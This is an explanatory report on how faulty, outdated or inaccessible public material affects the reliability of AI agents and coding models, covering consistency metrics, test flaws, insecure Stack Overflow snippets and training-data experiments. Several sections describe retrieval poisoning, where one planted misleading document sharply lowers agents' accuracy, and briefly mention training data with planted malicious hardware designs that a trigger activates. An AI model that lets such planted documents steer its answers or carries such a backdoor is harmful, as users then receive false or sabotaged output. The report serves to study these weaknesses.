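# How the quality and openness of public knowledge in a field affect the reliability of AI agents

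## How can public material make an AI agent more or less reliable?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, such as an answer, a summary or code. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command line. The model learned from public text and code, and the agent looks up more of it while it works. Some of that material is wrong or out of date, and some of what a task requires is behind a paywall or was never written down. Researchers have begun to measure how much these problems affect what agents do, mostly in programming, medicine and law.

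### Training, retrieval and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect a training corpus, a very large set of examples from across the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of those examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. The model's parametric knowledge is what it can then recall without looking anything up. The weights don't record which source each piece of knowledge came from, so there is no simple way to remove the effect of one bad web page from a finished model.

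In the next stage, post-training, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. For mathematics and code, they can often use a program to judge the outputs, for instance by running tests on the model's code. The quality of the checks matters at this stage, as well as the quality of the text.

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. Software around the model, called the scaffolding, runs a search and adds the documents it finds to the model's input. An agent can get a correction this way within hours of its publication, but the correction becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge only when developers train the model again.

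### What reliability means

Most tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks the agent got right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out much of what a user needs to know. They take four further properties from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

An agent is consistent if it does the same thing each time it meets the same task under the same conditions. An airline's refund agent that approves three of five identical requests and denies the other two is inconsistent. To measure consistency, the Princeton researchers run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. Two agents that are each right 60% of the time can therefore get very different scores. If one always solves the same 60 tasks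 out of 100 and always fails the other 40, p is 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1, the maximum. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can avoid giving it the 40 tasks it fails, which isn't possible with the second because it could fail any task.

Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when a database returns its fields in another order, a search tool times out, or a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. If it reports 80% confidence, it should succeed about 80% of the time, and its confidence should be higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Safety here means only how often an agent breaks a rule such as "do not expose personal data"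 and how severe the damage is when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because a rare catastrophe would barely change an average that includes many harmless successes.

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. More accurate agents were also not necessarily more reliable. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing and handling files, the group's results page *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 34.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.70, and another with 74.7% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.64.

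Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would be enough to make an agent reliable, but they note that current agents are far from it. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents doing high-stakes work unsupervised would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before it stopped mattering what kind of failures remained.

An agent that fails a task every time gets the same full consistency score as one that always succeeds, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. Bad source material can therefore leave an agent very consistent and wrong.

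### Quality and openness

Quality means how correct, current and complete public material is. Openness means whether people and machines can read, search and lawfully reuse it. The two vary independently. The official manual of a popular programming language is open and mostly sound. An old forum answer that tells readers to switch off a security check to get rid of an error message is just as open but faulty, and people may keep copying it for years. A careful clinical trial in a subscription journal is sound but closed. A night engineer may know which valve sticks in cold weather, but if nobody has written that down, neither a licence nor a crawler can make it available to an agent.

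A website may be open to people but block crawlers, so a doctor can read a page that the doctor's software cannot. Poor quality and restricted access also need different remedies. Correcting a manual does not give an agent access to a closed trial, and opening an archive of superseded guidelines could make the agent's search results worse.

### Through what the model learned

If faulty material is common in the training corpus, a model can learn the fault and reproduce it without any sign of a problem, because it learns what people usually write, whether or not it works. If the material is missing, the model has little to recall but can still produce a fluent answer. That answer may be a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systems still produce such statements and that they do worse in languages that are less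 common in their training data.

### Through what the agent retrieves

The evidence on this question is unusually direct because researchers can change a collection of documents far more easily than they can retrain a model. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave search agents 100 research questions. One asked which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document stated the answer, but an agent could work it out from certificate entries and delivery records, and a second set of records led to the same supplier. The researchers then added one short trade-magazine review that named a different supplier, left every true record in place and ran the agents again. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96.3% to 26.0%.

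GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one true record for each of the 100 questions. But it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1, and collected a complete chain of records for only 16 questions, down from 45. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, answered one of the 100 questions correctly in each of three runs with the false review present. It therefore got at least 97 questions wrong in all three runs, which gives an outcome consistency of at least 0.97 under the Princeton formula.

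These drops are probably close to a worst case, because in this test the agent can read the false answer directly but has to piece together the true one. When the team replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer outright, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right with the false review still there, up from 12 in the comparison run. So a single wrong page is more likely to mislead an agent in a subject where nobody has plainly written down the correct conclusion.

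Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar weakness in agents that write long reports. They added one misleading document to the material an agent could retrieve, leaving its model, instructions and tools unchanged. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average. Whether the misleading documents appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results made almost no difference. The researchers had also used the three models behind the open-source agents as fact-checkers when building the collection of misleading documents, and each model had classified every one of them as misleading. The models could recognise the false claims when fact-checking was their only task, but still adopted them during a longer task. Because the researchers wrote the documents to mislead, the result shows how agents respond to a bad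 source, but not how often they will encounter one.

Public material helps an agent only if the agent can find it. *DRNOISE* includes a small test of this. The team replaced the agent's search tool, which matched documents by meaning, with an older one that matches words. The collection stayed the same and the false review was absent, yet GPT-5.4's correct answers fell from 81 to 23.

More material does not always help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 288 runs in which two coding agents worked on 17 real tasks, with or without written notes about the software project. The notes did not measurably change how often the agents succeeded, because the agents were failing at the programming itself, which project notes could not fix. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it means that a gap in the documents matters only when the agent fails for lack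 of the missing knowledge.

### Through what the agent can check against

Programmers who change code run the project's tests, small programs that fail if the software misbehaves. An agent can do the same and use the execution feedback, the errors and test results, to correct itself. In a public software project, the tests are public, like the code, and they too have faults. Other fields have weaker equivalents. An agent can compare a medical answer with a guideline or a legal answer with a judgment, if it has access to them, but it cannot run a guideline or a judgment the way it runs a test.

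Public tests can be too lax to catch an AI agent's faulty repairs. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a widely used public framework for building websites. One component's "flush" command, which should output waiting text immediately, had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B made the component flush after every write but did not fix the command. Its repair also caused a new crash with outputs that had previously worked. It still passed Django's official test, which writes some text, calls the command, writes again and then checks only whether any flush has occurred. A second model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command properly and also passed, so the test did not distinguish a working repair from a broken one. Gao does not estimate how common such cases are. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks from public projects, *Engineering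 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a re-examination with stronger tests that found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing.

Lax tests also limit what an agent gains by trying again, a problem that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will almost certainly get a pass eventually, but the passing solution has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, however many attempts the agent makes.

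Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, a hand-checked version of SWE-bench. The audit covered problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI later judged roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro flawed as well, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces the flaws to the real software projects the tasks come from. An agent that trusts such a test may abandon a correct solution for a wrong one that passes.

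People misread these failures too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own benchmark's checks, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model.

Faulty tests can affect training, since developers use test results to reward the model. *ExecCritic* (2026) compares two versions of a code-repair model, one trained with feedback from reference tests and the other with feedback from model-generated tests. After a round of revision, the first solved 72.6% of problems and the second 70.9%, a small difference that comes from changing the tests used in training.

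Where no tests exist, an agent can write its own, but then any misunderstanding of the task may end up in both the code and the tests. *TensorBench* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own scores, where a pass shows that the code agrees with the agent's tests and that older functions still work. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports the same problem in programs that models wrote to judge other solutions. In eight of 16 programs with an unjustified condition, the model had tested its program only on solutions that met the condition, so every test passed and the mistake stayed hidden.

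These cases may overstate how much agents lose without good tests. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of automated program repair, agents finished most repairs in a single edit, without needing feedback from running the code. When they revised a repair after a test, the revision often failed to fix the problem.

### Two kinds of evidence

Several of the results above come from experiments that keep the model fixed and change the documents or the agent's access to them. If the answers then get worse, the change is the cause. A paired test in which the same agent works with and without library access is also this kind of experiment. Testing the effect of the training corpus this way requires training a model twice on different data. Because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, researchers can seldom do this except with smaller models. These experiments show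 that a fault can do harm, often using documents made for the experiment, but they don't show how often agents run into it.

The other kind of evidence compares fields or types of task as they are, which covers more ground but is much harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and hardly any on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but add that the benchmarks' difficulty or the way of testing may also play a part. *Key Findings*, the group's summary of its results, notes that the same agent can score very differently on the two. Programming and law also differ in several ways that could affect reliability. Programming has a great deal of open code, but it also has tests that agents can run in seconds and that developers can use to reward models during training.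 If agents turn out more reliable at programming, any of these could be the reason.

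## How do faulty code snippets and commands spread among people?

Programmers copied code from web pages long before AI could write it for them. Their usual source was Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where many answers include a snippet, a short piece of code that readers can paste into their own programs. Before AI assistants existed, several research groups traced what happened to faulty snippets. Coding models were later trained on much of the same public material.

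### How many programs contain faulty snippets

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million free Android apps for insecure code that also appears on Stack Overflow. From a March 2016 copy of the site, they collected the 3,834 distinct Android snippets that call a security library, such as one for encryption. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third helped when they disagreed. They marked a snippet insecure only if it was plainly so, for example if it used a broken encryption method or had a secret key written into the code. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest based on the words and symbols in them. In total, 1,161 snippets (30%) were labelled insecure. In tests, about nine in ten of the snippets that the classifier flagged were insecure, but it missed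 roughly a quarter of the insecure ones.

Matching snippets to apps was harder because Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, without their source code. The researchers converted snippets and apps into the same intermediate form and graphed how the instructions in each method (a named block of code) depend on one another. They counted a snippet as present if the graphs were at least 91% similar and the app's method contained all of the snippet's security calls and fixed values, such as keys. A snippet could therefore still match if a few lines had been reordered, but not if a key had been changed.

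"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?", a 2017 study of 1.3 million Android apps, found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the apps and insecure ones in 15.0%, or 196,403 apps. A single insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the others together appeared in 43,941.

When an app opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, and a component called a TrustManager checks that it is genuine. The snippet replaces this component with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. Someone who controls the Wi-Fi network can then impersonate the server and read the traffic.

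*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) relied more on human reviewers. Three reviewers read 2,056 distinct snippets from answers whose web addresses appear in source files on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their projects. After discussion with a larger group, they judged 99 snippets to be vulnerable. Before the discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, so another group might have picked somewhat different snippets.

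The study counted 2,859 files on GitHub that link to one of the 69 answers containing these snippets, although its abstract gives this figure as the number of projects that reused them. The team then searched for words characteristic of each flawed snippet and found 287 files that may contain the flaw. A manual check put the accuracy of this search at 79%. Programmers had corrected the flaw in 34 of the files and left it in the other 253.

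### Where the copies came from

When a Stack Overflow snippet matches code in an app, either could have been copied from the other, or, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge, both could have come from a third place. The origin is most doubtful for the snippet that dominates their count. Its empty methods contain no instructions to compare, so the researchers matched it by the methods' names, and a programmer trying to get rid of a certificate error could write the same empty methods unaided. Code in questions also matched far more apps (198,347) than code in answers (40,786). People who ask a question usually post code they already have, so some of it was probably in circulation before they posted it. The 15% figure is therefore better evidence of how common these faults were in apps than of how many came from Stack Overflow.

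The C++ study has firmer evidence of where the code came from, because the programmers linked to the answer. But it misses everyone who copied without giving credit. Verdi and colleagues cite a survey of 122 Stack Overflow users in which about half had done this.

People also copy code from software projects onto Stack Overflow. In *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues compared 111 public Java projects with 72,365 snippets from accepted answers, which the asker had marked as solving the problem. They read 2,289 matching pairs and found strong evidence, usually a statement in the answer itself, that 153 snippets had been copied from a particular project. For 100 of these snippets, the project had since changed its own version. Most of the changes improved features, but ten fixed bugs that remained in the Stack Overflow snippet.

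The researchers then searched 130,719 GitHub projects for the 100 outdated snippets. They found 47 exact copies outside the original projects, 12 of them with a bug. Thirty-two had probably arrived as part of a whole file from the original project, since they still had its licence header and comments. Another 13 had nothing to show where they came from, and the remaining two cited other Stack Overflow posts with the same code. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues conclude that outdated answers had done little damage. They searched only public projects, so companies' private code may also contain copies.

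### Whether anyone corrects the snippets

Stack Overflow's users can edit answers, so a fault that researchers found in 2016 may be gone today. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier studies of the site's code with newer data, and four gave different results. In one study of Python code, for instance, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%.

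A study of C and C++ code found that revision helps: 41.8% of weak snippets revised at least three times had improved. In a replication with data from 2022, the figure was 7.4%. Edits to the site can't explain all of this difference, because the replication also used a newer version of the static analyser (a program that searches code for known faults without running it) and skipped a step that had removed code in other programming languages. Two of the study's findings did hold: about 93% of weak snippets had been weak from their first version, and most had never been revised (69% in the original study and 81% in the replication).

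The insecure Android snippets changed least. Jallow and Bugiel located 2,370 of the snippets that Fischer's group had labelled, including 687 insecure ones, of which users fixed nine between March 2016 and September 2023. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people know enough about encryption to spot and repair such faults. They also estimate that the site now has more insecure snippets than it did at the time of the original study, because the number of answers on these topics had nearly doubled. They could not rerun the original classifier and did not repeat the comparison with apps, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 15%. They also did not repeat the C++ tracing study or the work on outdated Java code.

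### A cargo-cult command: tcp_tw_recycle

Server settings spread much as code does. A cargo-cult command is one that people copy because others use it, without knowing what it does or whether it still applies. Bernat's *Coping with the TCP TIME-WAIT state on busy Linux servers* explains a well-known example, the Linux setting net.ipv4.tcp_tw_recycle.

When two computers end a connection, the one that closed it first keeps a record of it in a state called TIME-WAIT, which lasts one minute on Linux. The record prevents a late packet from being mistaken for part of a new connection between the same addresses and ports. A server that takes 10,000 new connections a second will hold about 600,000 such records, which can alarm an administrator who lists them. They are usually harmless, and 40,000 incoming connections in this state need less than 10 megabytes of memory.

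The setting made Linux delete the records sooner. The wait depended on how quickly the other computer usually replied, and would be about half a second in Bernat's example. Linux still had to keep out late packets, so it relied on the timestamps that each computer adds to its packets from its own clock. It stored the latest timestamp from each remote address, and for the next minute it dropped any packet from that address with an earlier timestamp.

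This works only if each address belongs to a single computer. In a home or an office, many devices usually share one public address, and their timestamp clocks differ. Suppose a laptop's clock reads 9,000,000 and a phone's clock on the same network reads 2,000,000. The laptop visits a website, the server closes the connection, and Linux stores 9,000,000 for the shared address. If the phone tries to connect within the next minute, its first packet has a timestamp of about 2,000,000, so the server drops it as a leftover from an old connection. The phone gets no reply, but the laptop can still use the site.

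The administrator sees the shorter list of records they wanted. The failures affect visitors, and only some of them, so they are hard to trace to the setting. Linux 4.10 began adding a random offset to each connection's timestamps, so even one computer's timestamps no longer rose reliably from one connection to the next. This broke the setting whether or not visitors shared an address. Linux 4.12 removed the setting in 2017.

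Bernat traces its popularity to the kernel's documentation, which explained little about tcp_tw_recycle or a related setting, tcp_tw_reuse. Numerous tuning guides advised readers to switch both on. The manual page for TCP, the part of Linux that handles these connections, did warn about shared addresses, but someone who pasted two lines from a guide had no particular reason to look there. On a web server, tcp_tw_reuse does nothing for incoming connections, while tcp_tw_recycle locked some visitors out. Bernat does not count the guides or the servers that followed them, so the example shows how such advice spreads but not how much harm it did.

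### Why faulty snippets last

Many faulty snippets appear to work. An empty TrustManager makes the error message go away and lets the app connect. Another snippet, which Fischer and colleagues found in 18,000 apps, encrypts data in ECB mode, which is vulnerable to known attacks, but the app still decrypts the data correctly. They also cite a laboratory study in which developers who used Stack Overflow wrote the most functional but least secure code, while those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code that worked less well.

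Some faults appear only occasionally. One popular C++ answer, which Verdi and colleagues examined, generates random text from an alphabet of 62 letters and digits. The code picks from 63 characters because it mistakenly includes the invisible end-of-text marker that C++ stores after the last one. About one pick in 63 is the marker, which cuts the text short. For a ten-character password, the chance of this is 1 − (62/63)¹⁰, or about 15%, so a programmer who tries the code two or three times will probably see nothing wrong.

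Obsolete settings can be even harder to notice. The Linux kernel documentation's *IP Sysctl* still lists tcp_fack and tcp_low_latency, with a note that they no longer have any effect. A guide that recommends them does no damage, but its readers get no sign that the advice is out of date.

People also copy snippets without their warnings, which on Stack Overflow are often in comments below the code. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings, including the empty TrustManager, turned up in more apps than those without. The warnings are unlikely to have encouraged copying. Popular posts probably attract both more comments and more copying, since insecure answers with a warning had about 16,500 views on average, compared with 10,000 for those without.

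Licences get lost in the same way, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone may lawfully reuse the code. Of the 200 experienced answerers who told Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues that they post code, 197 did not include a licence with it. The researchers also found 214 snippets whose licence was missing or differed from that of the matching code elsewhere. These snippets had 7,112 matches in 2,427 other GitHub projects. Some of these uses may be legitimate, since a project's own developer can post code under new terms.

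Correcting a faulty snippet often takes more than one person, because a reader has to report the problem and someone has to fix it. Of 87 Stack Overflow visitors in the same group's survey, 57 had run into problems with code they had copied, and 36 of those never reported them. Among 131 answerers who had heard that their code was outdated, 26 rarely or never fixed it. Jallow and Bugiel counted 3.1 million posts with at least one comment about security, but only about 98,000 of them also had an edit whose description mentioned security. This undercounts repairs, because most edits have no description.

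When somebody corrects an answer, the existing copies don't change. The random-text answer exists in versions with and without the counting error, so whether a program has the fault depends on which version its programmer pasted. Verdi and colleagues sent 174 reports to GitHub projects that contained vulnerable code and received 15 replies. None of the developers who replied disputed the fault, but only two said they had fixed it, and eight kept the code because they believed attackers could not reach it.

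Reporting faulty code directly to the projects that use it can get it fixed or removed. One function in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, could give wrong results when two parts of a program used it at the same time. Hadoop's developers rewrote it in February 2013, but the old version remained in a Stack Overflow answer from 2009. Years later, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues found the old version in two popular projects, deeplearning4j and Apache Hive. The researchers could not tell where either project had got it. After they reported the fault, the deeplearning4j developers wrote their own fix, and the Hive developers deleted the function after finding that nothing in their project used it.

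## Do coding models reproduce the faults of public code?

When a coding model writes insecure code, it is usually impossible to tell whether it learned the fault from public code or made the mistake on its own, because most AI developers don't publish their training data. The clearest test is to train the same model twice, once with the faulty code and once without it.

### Training with and without the faulty code

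Improta, Tufano and colleagues ran this test on Python in *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025). They took functions from The Stack, a public collection of code in 30 languages, and kept those with a written description. That gave them 4,413,130 functions for training and another 551,641 for the final test.

They then used Semgrep, a static analyser, to check the training functions against 686 rules. It flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%), and another 37,253 (0.84%) were not valid Python. About half of the problems were lapses in good practice, such as requesting a web page without setting a time limit. About a fifth of the flagged functions had security flaws.

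The researchers used a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion weights, small by current standards, which its developers had already trained on a large corpus. They fine-tuned, or further trained, one copy on all 4.4 million functions and another on the 4,156,154 that remained after they removed the flagged and invalid ones. Both copies then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions, each accompanied by the function's opening line.

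Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% of those from the second, a relative reduction of 63%. When only one copy's function was flagged, it was the first copy's about six times as often as the second's. One description asked for a hash (a short calculated code) of a vehicle's listing number. The first copy used MD5, an old method that Semgrep flags as insecure, and the second used the stronger SHA-256.

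Cleaning the data did not make the code less likely to work. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the first copy solved 51% and the second 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What the experiment proves

The two copies had the same starting point and training method, so the flagged functions are by far the most likely cause of the difference. The second copy also learned from 6% fewer examples, but such a small reduction is unlikely to have made its code cleaner.

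The 63% covers all kinds of problems, and the result for security is weaker. Semgrep found 73,251 problems in the first copy's output, of which 6.87% concerned security, and 22,466 in the second's, of which 12.29% did. Security problems therefore fell by 45%, from roughly 5,030 to 2,760, while lapses in good practice fell by about 75%.

The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to score the output, so any fault it has no rule for stayed in the data and wasn't counted in the results. If the second copy had replaced a fault that Semgrep recognises with one that it doesn't, the score would have improved. The researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's flags by hand and found that 97.75% were real problems, so false alarms can't explain the result. Scoring the output with a different analyser would have shown whether the code also improved in ways that Semgrep can't detect.

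The figure also may not carry over well to larger models. The experiment changed only the fine-tuning data, which came last in training and had the same format as the test. A faulty function in a pre-training corpus of trillions of words probably has less influence. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which two models learned from filtered and unfiltered versions of another public dataset, CodeSearchNet. Filtering improved security only slightly, but both models rarely wrote correct code, so this result is weak evidence either way.

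### Where the remaining faults come from

Semgrep flagged about 11,900 of the functions the second copy wrote, although it had flagged none of that copy's fine-tuning examples. Some of these faults may date from pre-training. Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the functions the model wrote before fine-tuning, a higher share than for either fine-tuned copy. But the pre-training corpus isn't public, so Improta and colleagues could not check whether it contained the same faults. The original model was also generally worse at the task. It solved only 39% of the HumanEval problems, and 15.45% of its functions were not valid Python.

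Other faults seem to come from the model itself. The first copy often left out the parentheses needed to run a method in Python, and it wrote "if" statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition is true. Both faults were rare in its fine-tuning data.

The results for invalid code support the same conclusion. Only 0.84% of the training functions were invalid, compared with 7.13% of those the first copy wrote. Removing every invalid example that Semgrep could find from the training data lowered the model's rate to 6.68%, a relative reduction of 6%. So many of the model's bad coding practices seem to have come from the fine-tuning data, but few of its syntax errors did.

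### Which other links rest on experiments

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers and sorts the reported links between training data and generated code into 12 families. The table below orders the families by the strongest evidence the review describes for each. The number of papers on a link shows how much attention it has received, not how strong it is.

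| Problem in the training data | Problem in the generated code | Papers | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or obsolete code | Incorrect code | 14 | Experiment: pre-training with and without code that fails to compile |
| Descriptions that don't match the code | Incorrect, insecure or unclear code | 11 | Experiment: hand-picked against unfiltered security fixes |
| Too little material on a topic | Mostly incorrect code | 22 | Experiment: specialised against general examples, in equal numbers |
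| Lopsided mix of topics or languages | Mostly incorrect code | 17 | Experiments that vary the mix |
| Leaked test problems | Ignored instructions, trouble with unfamiliar problems | 3 | Experiment with deliberate leaks |
| Slow code | Slow code | 4 | Experiment: training on pairs of fast and slow solutions |
| Unclear code | Unclear code | 2 | Small experiment: people rated 50 outputs |
| Vulnerable code | Vulnerable code | 10 | Experiment, but with planted malicious code |
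| Duplicates | Repetitive or incorrect code | 3 | Experiment that changed several things at once |
| Missing error handling | Fragile code, weak tests | 2 | Experiment that changed several things at once |
| Secrets and licensed code | Leaks and copying | 6 | Observation of outputs |
| Badly structured code | Badly structured code | 1 | Observation, with training data as a suggested cause |

Unlike the Python study, the experiment in the first row changed the pre-training data while keeping the model's design and the amount of training text fixed. Removing samples that failed to compile led to more correct code.

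Most of the evidence on vulnerable code is correlational. One audit found 19,944 files in public code collections whose later versions fix known vulnerabilities, and another study found that GitHub's Copilot reproduced vulnerable code more often than the corrected version. In the experiment, researchers planted malicious hardware designs in the training data, and the model reproduced them when a request contained a trigger. This shows that a model can learn a vulnerability, but not how often it learns one from ordinary public code. The 45% reduction in the Python study is better evidence on that question, although He and colleagues list the study under broken code because of its small effect on syntax errors.

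### Are models more or less secure than the people they learned from?

An early comparison found that a model's security faults only partly matched those in public code, which suggests that it wasn't simply repeating that code. *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared 108 Java snippets from GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, with 108 from Stack Overflow answers to the same security-related questions. A static analyser found 248 vulnerabilities in the model's code, 18% fewer than the 302 in the human code. Weak encryption and hashing were the most common faults in both. But after the researchers removed repeats within each snippet, only 25% of the vulnerabilities appeared in both the model's code and the matching human code.

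Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, similarly compared nine newer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with human answers on Stack Overflow. The comparison covers 31 programming tasks, nearly all security-sensitive, with 411 samples from the models and 117 from Stack Overflow. Each sample's score is the share of the relevant safe practices it contains minus the share of the unsafe ones. The models averaged 0.40 and the Stack Overflow answers averaged 0.12.

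The gap between model-written programs and human answers was widest where a well-known library provides the safe solution. All of the model-written programs for storing passwords used a suitable hashing method, compared with 17% of the human answers. In the database tasks, 12% of the human answers and none of the model-written programs pasted a user's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands.

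The models did worse with secrets, such as the key an app uses to identify itself to a login service. The detectors found a secret written into the code in 36% of the model programs they checked for one, and in none of the human answers they checked. These were often placeholders, which are dangerous if a programmer ships them unchanged. Hamer and colleagues had found the same tendency in GPT-3.5, whose code contained 36 hard-coded credentials, compared with 20 in the human code.

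Some of these differences may reflect how complete the code is. The model programs averaged 1,801 characters and the human answers 552. A short fragment that leaves out the login key can't expose it, but it also gets no credit for protections its author assumed were elsewhere. Ten of the 31 tasks had no human sample, so the two averages cover different mixes of tasks. The detectors only search for text patterns, so a program can get credit for containing the right library call even if it uses the call wrongly.

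Rashidi suggests that the models do better because they also learned from recent guidance, while many highly rated Stack Overflow answers predate it. If so, the models' good practices come from public material, as do some of their faults. An old, popular answer would then have less influence on a model once enough newer material contradicts it.

### Outdated interfaces

As software libraries change, their developers mark old functions as deprecated, which means they may still work but programmers should stop using them. Da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, gave the same description of a wildlife-tracking app to three tools that build complete web apps from plain-language requests. Each tool built the app three times. A static analyser flagged 204 uses of deprecated functions in the three versions from one tool, Lovable, more than half of the problems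 it found in them. No single type of problem dominated in the apps from v0, another of the tools.

da Mota attributes the result to training data in which old functions are more common than their replacements. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. One of Lovable's three apps had only 59 problems of any kind, while the others had 167 and 164. The training data can't explain that difference if the same model wrote all three. Lovable also starts each project from a template, so an outdated component in the template, or one that the tool used many times, could account for many of the flags.

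A test in the programming language Rust described by He and colleagues measures the effect of missing material more directly. Models solved 56.1% of tasks that relied on interfaces from before the end of their training data, but only 32.5% of those that relied on later ones. In this case the old code was correct when it was published, but the models had not seen what replaced it.

### Security flaws in what agents build

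Agents now write whole applications, often without anyone reading the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. The scan detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python had the highest rate.

Tests of larger pieces of work find flaws more often. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports on a trial by DryRun Security, a company that sells code-scanning software. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a family allergy tracker and a racing game, one feature at a time, from instructions that did not mention security. DryRun's own scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 sets of changes the agents submitted.

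Many of these flaws don't look like copied snippets. For example, every project contained code to limit how many requests a user could make, but no agent had connected it to the application. The agents also wrote working login checks for ordinary requests but didn't apply them to the game's live connections. An agent could have learned from public code how to write each part correctly and still have failed to put the parts together.

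Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six newer agents on code that had once contained a real vulnerability. They made three tasks from each of 150 such cases, 450 in total, by removing a function or a few lines, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The agent had to rewrite the missing code from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

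Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. These figures don't show how often agents write insecure code in everyday work, because the researchers favoured large projects and vulnerabilities that had required long fixes.

An agent that fails the security test has usually left the same vulnerability as the original programmer. It may have learned the flaw from its training data, which may include the public projects that most of the cases come from. It may also have overlooked the danger for the same reason the programmer did, because nothing in the task drew attention to it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test with a model that had not been trained on the vulnerable project or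 others like it.

### Shell commands and server settings

There is much less evidence on whether models inherit faulty commands from public code. *BashCoder-R1* (Xu, 2026) notes that models' scripts for Bash, a common Linux command line, often omit error checks or rely on fragile assumptions about the computer they run on, but it does not trace these faults to particular training material.

One task in Rashidi's comparison was to run a command on a file that the user names. The unsafe way is to pass the whole line to the shell, the program that interprets commands. If the user enters a file name followed by a semicolon and a second command, the shell runs both. The samples were small, with only 12 model programs and seven human answers. The detector found the unsafe method in five of the programs (42%) and one of the answers (14%).

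Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, collected 89 insecure patterns from GitHub scripts that set up servers automatically. They wrote a request based on each pattern and gave the requests to two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 7% of the resulting scripts were secure. However, the researchers designed the requests to invite insecure settings, for instance by asking for an outdated encryption method. The models may just have been following instructions, so the low figure is better evidence that they seldom objected to bad instructions than that they had learned bad settings.

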